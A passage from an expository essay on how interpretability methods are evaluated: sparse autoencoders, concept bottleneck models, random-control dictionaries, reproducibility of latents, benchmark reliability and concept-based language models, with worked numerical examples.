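A more basic objection is that fine-tuning changes the model that researchers wanted to explain. Chen and colleagues accept that this rules the method out for some uses, but reply that splicing in an autoencoder already alters the model, and that fine-tuning makes the altered model more faithful to the original. Fine-tuning also moved the activations in layers after the splice slightly closer to the original ones, which is some evidence that the model didn't learn to reach the same answers in a completely different way.

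Even so, the fine-tuned model differs slightly from the original. Without an autoencoder, the fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B scored 68.8% on MMLU, and the original scored 70.0%. A company that used the fine-tuned model to find out why its deployed model did something would be studying an altered copy.

Training the autoencoder itself to preserve the model's predictions, called "end-to-end" training, avoids this problem but takes much longer. For Gemma-2-2B, whose original loss was 2.476 nats, end-to-end training took 243 hours to reach a loss of 2.57, while an ordinary autoencoder with a fine-tuned model reached the same loss in 12 hours. On Llama-3.2-1B, end-to-end training was also slower but eventually reached a lower loss.

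### Do accuracy gaps hide failures too?

Like a completeness score, the accuracy gap of a concept bottleneck model is based on averages, so it can hide a complete failure on some classes. In Marcou and colleagues' results, a linear classifier given the true values of 22 bird attributes was right 84.91% of the time. All photographs of a species share the same 22 values, so the classifier is right on either all of them or none. If the species are equally common, it gets every photograph wrong for about 30 of the 200 species.

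A classifier that is somewhat unreliable on every species could also have an accuracy of 85%. Someone using a bird guide might prefer that to a classifier that can never identify 30 species, but both have the same average accuracy.

The skin lesion results from De Santis and colleagues are ambiguous in the same way. Their bottleneck's accuracy, averaged equally over seven classes, was 5.2 points lower than the black box's. That gap could come from a loss of about 5 points in every class, or from a loss of more than 36 points in one class and none in the others. If that one class were melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, the concentrated loss would be much worse for patients.

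However, an accuracy gap doesn't make failures look small the way loss recovered does, because it isn't scaled against a very poor baseline and every mistake counts equally. With seven equally weighted classes, losing one completely can lower accuracy by up to 14 points, which is easy to notice. With 200 classes the drop is at most half a point, and with 1,000 it is at most a tenth of a point.

Class-level failures are also easier to find than lost abilities in a language model. Every test image has a class label, so researchers can report accuracy for each class or use Yeh and colleagues' completeness score for single classes. The text used to test a language model has no labels for the abilities needed to predict each token. Researchers have to decide which abilities to test, and they may not think of the one the autoencoder has damaged.

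## How much of each score comes from units a person can understand?

Neither completeness nor loss recovered depends on whether a person can understand the units that carry the information, so both scores can reach 100% even if none of those units are understandable.

### Perfect scores without an explanation

A set of concept directions can reach perfect completeness if it has as many directions as the activation vector has dimensions. Even random directions work, because they are almost always linearly independent and so preserve all the information in the activation.

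Suppose the activation vector is (3, 4) and the two concept directions are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The concept scores are 3 and 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. The first score is the vector's first coordinate, and g can compute the second coordinate as (5 − 0.6 × 3) / 0.8 = 4. The frozen later layers then receive the original vector, so completeness is 1. For the VGG-16 layer with 512 numbers per position, 512 random directions would also give a completeness of 1.

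This works only if the concept scores are plain inner products, as in Yeh and colleagues' 2022 review. Their original version sets every cosine below a threshold to zero. With a threshold of 0.2 in 512 dimensions, only about three in a million random directions would pass for any given vector, so almost all of g's inputs would be zero. A small g also couldn't rebuild the whole vector exactly, but it only has to get the label right, which may take far fewer directions, as it did for the bottlenecks built on random strings.

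A dictionary that uses each of the model's own neurons as a latent reconstructs the neurons' outputs exactly, so the loss gap is 0 and loss recovered is 100%. But neurons are the hard-to-interpret units that autoencoders were meant to replace. The residual stream has no neurons, but a dictionary with two latents per coordinate, one for positive values and one for negative values, also reconstructs it exactly.

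Limiting the number of active latents rules out this solution but not every trivial one. Gao and colleagues note that an unlimited dictionary could reconstruct activations perfectly with a single active latent. It would need one entry for each possible activation vector. For a test text of a million tokens, a million entries would be enough, and most could be accurately described only as "this token in this passage".

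Some trained autoencoders are fairly close to the first case. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) report an autoencoder for Pythia-160M that recovers 97.2% of the loss with about 1,860 active latents per token, although the activation vector has only 768 numbers. Two latents per coordinate would recover 100% with at most 768 active.

### Dictionaries with random parts

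In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether an autoencoder that reconstructs well with few active latents has found the real features. They used artificial activations with known features, which were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. Each activation vector was a sum of about 20 of these directions. They then trained four kinds of autoencoder with exactly 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones.

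When all the features were equally common, three of the four kinds of sparse autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, which limits the number of active latents per batch instead of per token, only three of the 3,200 true directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent. The fourth kind, TopK, found 99.9% of the features.

In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times as common as others. All four kinds of sparse autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK found 43% of the features and the other three found 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. Many different sets of 20 directions from a large dictionary can add up to roughly the same vector of 100 numbers, so a good approximation doesn't imply that the autoencoder found the right directions.

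Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so there the researchers used controls. They trained autoencoders on the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B after layer 12, each with 73,728 latents and about 160 active per token, and kept part of each control random:

- Frozen decoder: the dictionary directions stay at their random starting values, and the autoencoder learns only when to use them.
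- Frozen encoder: random weights decide which texts activate each latent, and the autoencoder learns the directions and the activation thresholds.
- Soft-frozen decoder: each direction can move, but its cosine with its random starting direction has to stay at 0.8 or above.

Korznikov and colleagues' summary compares controls with trained autoencoders on interpretability (0.87 for controls, 0.90 for trained autoencoders), probing (0.69 and 0.72) and editing (0.73 and 0.72). To measure interpretability, one language model describes a latent, and a second uses the description to predict which of 100 passages activate the latent. Probing measures how well the single best latent predicts a property such as the topic of a news article. Editing tests whether changing some latents can, for example, make the model place Paris in Japan while still answering other questions about Paris correctly.

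The summary figures for probing and editing come from different controls. The table shows results for all three controls on BatchTopK autoencoders, averaged over three training runs.

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

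No control matches the trained autoencoder on every measure. The frozen decoder comes closest on probing but is much worse at editing and leaves almost three times as much variance unexplained. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, the trained autoencoders explained significantly more variance than the controls in all 30 comparisons. They were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

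Random guessing is right half the time on the probing tasks, so these scores should also be measured relative to 0.5. By that measure, the frozen decoder keeps (0.692 − 0.5) / (0.721 − 0.5), or 87%, of the trained autoencoder's advantage over guessing. The soft-frozen decoder keeps 72% and the frozen encoder 62%.

The editing score averages how often the targeted fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. On Llama-3-8B, one control explained none of the variance and still scored 0.485, while the trained autoencoder scored 0.527. A small difference between a control and a trained autoencoder means little there, because both score close to 0.5. The result for Gemma's layer 12 is more informative, because the trained autoencoder and the soft-frozen control both score above 0.7.

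The soft-frozen control can learn a good deal about the features. Each of its directions must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction, which lets it turn by up to 37 degrees. A direction that starts at right angles to a feature can therefore end up with a cosine of 0.6 to it, whereas a random direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any given feature lying within reach of one of the control's directions is below 10⁻³¹⁵, but they count a feature as within reach only if a direction could match it exactly.

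A stricter version supports the researchers' view better. With a minimum cosine of 0.95, a direction that starts at right angles to a feature can reach a cosine of only 0.31 with it. Variance explained fell to 0.691, but the editing score was still 0.681 and the probing score 0.637. Much of the editing score therefore doesn't require directions that closely match individual features.

Korznikov and colleagues also measured the cross-entropy loss with the reconstructions spliced in. The frozen decoder and frozen encoder did modestly worse than trained autoencoders. The soft-frozen decoder matched, and sometimes beat, fully trained ReLU autoencoders, an older type that limits activity with a penalty.

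Part of the probing result may come from dictionary size, because among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with a given property by chance. An autoencoder with a frozen decoder also learns when to activate each latent, and both probing and the written descriptions depend on those activations. So the controls don't show that trained latents are meaningless, and Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than of autoencoders in general.

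### Do the same latents come back?

If latents correspond to real features of the model, a second training run should produce most of them again. Ghosh and colleagues tested this by training autoencoders on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and comparing each with one of the same design trained on 500 million.

They paired the latents of the two dictionaries one to one to maximize total cosine similarity. They did this once with the encoder weights, which determine when a latent is active, and once with the decoder directions. A latent counts as shared if both pairings give it the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7.

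For the Pythia-160M autoencoder with about 1,860 active latents, loss recovered was 0.972 with 5 million tokens, 0.977 with 50 million and 0.967 with 500 million. The table shows how the share of matching latents changed for BatchTopK autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B.

| Training tokens | Same partner in both pairings | Shared latents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
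| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

In the Gemma BatchTopK autoencoders, loss recovered rose by only 0.005 to 0.007 between 5 and 50 million tokens, while the fraction of latents that were shared grew thirteenfold. Judged by loss recovered alone, 5 million tokens would seem nearly enough, partly because the zero baseline makes the improvement look smaller. The remaining loss gap shrank by 29% in one autoencoder, where loss recovered rose from 0.979 to 0.985, and by 33% to 38% in the others.

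Having the same partner in both pairings is weak evidence that two latents mean the same thing. In one pair with medium cosine similarity, the first latent responded to medical words, especially ones about cancer, and the second to mathematical expressions and code. In a pair with high cosine similarity, both responded to comparatives, such as those followed by "than".

Some of the agreement may also come from the two runs starting from the same random values. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give, both latents have the same index number in their dictionaries (2782 in one pair), which would be very unlikely without a shared start. Korznikov and colleagues found that most directions in one autoencoder were still close to their starting values after 5% of training, when it already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% by the end. A shared start could therefore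 make two dictionaries look more alike than they would if the runs were independent.

In an earlier study, Paulo and Belrose compared autoencoders that differed only in their random seed and found that about 30% of features were shared. More data may therefore not bring the overlap with a reference run close to 100%. Ghosh and colleagues prove that two runs converge on the same latents as the data grows, but only under strong conditions. The training objective must have a single best dictionary, apart from the order of its latents, and training must find it. If several dictionaries reconstruct equally well, more data won't determine which one a run finds.

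Latents that don't recur across runs may still be useful, because two runs could describe the same part of activation space with different directions. But a claim about a particular latent is harder to defend if that latent doesn't appear in another run.

### How reliable are the tests of readability?

The comparisons so far rely on noisy benchmarks. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six of the tests in SAEBench. For the first check, he ran each test five times on the same autoencoder with different random seeds and calculated how much two single results must differ before the difference is unlikely to be noise.

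| Test | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|
| Editing (RAVEL) | 0.004 |
| Probing, larger version with 113 datasets, one latent | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.016 |
| Probing, standard version, one latent | 0.035 |

The gap of 0.03 between the frozen decoder and the trained autoencoder on probing is smaller than the limit for that test, so a single run of each couldn't have established it. The gap of 0.03 on interpretability is above the limit, although the two papers don't run that test in exactly the same way. Chanin's limits include only the noise from repeating the test, and retraining the autoencoder adds more. In Korznikov and colleagues' results, the trained autoencoder's editing score had a standard deviation of 0.049 over three training runs, so its difference of 0.008 from the soft-frozen control is well within the noise.

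Next, Chanin checked whether the tests could be used to distinguish similar autoencoders by training four variants of one design three times each. Only seven of 34 measures showed differences between the variants that were clearly larger than chance would produce. These were the four basic measures of reconstruction, two versions of the larger probing test, and the editing score. Automated interpretability was not among them. So the measures that best distinguish similar autoencoders are mostly those that don't assess whether the latents make sense to a person.

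A test can also be precise but measure the wrong thing. To check for this, Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on artificial activations with 16,384 known features. Standard probing tracked the autoencoders' true quality fairly well but stopped distinguishing among the better ones. Probes using 16 latents classified single features with more than 99% accuracy for almost every trained autoencoder, even though the average cosine between matched latents and true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Chanin couldn't check automated interpretability or editing this way because both need real text.

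Two tests failed badly. Spurious correlation removal (SCR), which measures whether deleting latents removes a bias from a classifier, ranked 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders above an ideal one built from the true features. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) measures whether deleting latents damages the classifier for one class without affecting the rest. At its standard setting, TPP scores were unrelated to how well the latents matched the true features. When more latents were deleted, both scores fell as training continued on real activations, as if training made the autoencoders worse. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both tests.

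Ghosh and colleagues report that the perturbation score hardly depends on the amount of training data. If the score doesn't track the quality of the latents, this result is little evidence that the latents are good.

### Keeping only what the descriptions capture

Making an autoencoder more interpretable often reduces how much loss it recovers. The table shows this for six ReLU autoencoders, each with about 16,000 latents, that Ghosh and colleagues trained on 500 million tokens from Gemma-2-2B. They differ only in the strength of the penalty that limits activity. Interpretability is again how accurately a language model predicts a latent's activity from its description.

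| Active latents per token | Loss recovered | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| 1,290 | 0.995 | 0.712 |
| 914 | 0.993 | 0.734 |
| 564 | 0.990 | 0.749 |
| 271 | 0.984 | 0.785 |
| 163 | 0.977 | 0.802 |
| 84 | 0.964 | 0.849 |

The least readable of these autoencoders recovers the most loss. The most readable one scores only three percentage points lower on loss recovered, but its loss gap is about seven times as large.

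*Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* comes closest to measuring how much loss the descriptions themselves would recover, which neither column measures. The researchers gave Llama 3 Instruct 8B a latent's description and a passage of text, and asked it to rate from zero to ten how active the latent should be. They replaced the real activations with these predictions and ran the rest of Pythia-160M as usual. This removes anything a latent encodes that its description omits.

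Even with its real activations, the transcoder raised the model's loss to that of a Pythia checkpoint trained on 25% of the data. When predictions replaced all the activations, loss recovered was close to zero. An autoencoder on the residual stream, also with its real activations, raised the loss to that of a checkpoint trained on only about 10% of the data.

Descriptions can predict activity well in a test and still fail as a replacement. One likely reason is that latents are rarely active, while the tests use many examples in which they are. Korznikov and colleagues test each latent on 50 passages that activate it and 50 that don't. Suppose a language model is right 90% of the time on both kinds, and their dictionary of 73,728 latents has 160 active. The model would correctly switch on 144 of the active latents, but it would also switch on about 7,357 that should be off, so only about 2%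 of the latents it switched on would be right.

The latents may still be meaningful despite this result. The descriptions may be poor, an eight-billion-parameter model may apply them badly, and a scale from zero to ten is coarse. The experiment also covers only one MLP in a small model. A better language model might recover more of the loss with the same latents, so the result is a lower limit on what descriptions could do. But until someone shows this, we can't credit a high loss-recovered score to the descriptions.

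For concept bottleneck models, the hard bottleneck is a simpler version of this test. Even with short lists of concepts, Marcou and colleagues' hard bottlenecks kept about three quarters of the black box's advantage over guessing. That is much better than the result for written descriptions, but tasks such as choosing among 200 bird species using expert-chosen attributes are also much easier than predicting the next word in any text.

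### Language models with named concepts

Developers can also build named concepts into a language model from the start and add a residual for everything the concepts miss, as Guide Labs did with Steerling-8B (2026). In such models, the share of each prediction that comes from the concepts depends heavily on how one measures it.

A model's next-word probabilities depend only on the differences between the words' scores. Suppose each score is the sum of a contribution from the concepts and one from the residual. The concepts add 8 to the scores of both "yes" and "no", and the residual adds 2 to "yes" and nothing to "no". The concepts supply 80% of the score for "yes" and all of the score for "no", but with the concepts alone, both words have a probability of one half. The residual raises the probability of "yes" to 88%, so it accounts for the model's entire preference for "yes".

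If "yes" is the right answer, switching the residual off would raise the loss from 0.13 to 0.69 nats, the same as a coin toss. If a coin toss scores zero, the concepts would get no credit, despite their 80% share of the score.

A fair figure for named concepts would also exclude any that the model discovered and someone described later. As with an autoencoder's latents, their descriptions may not capture what they contribute. Even a concept named in advance can carry extra information, so its contribution may not be what its name suggests.
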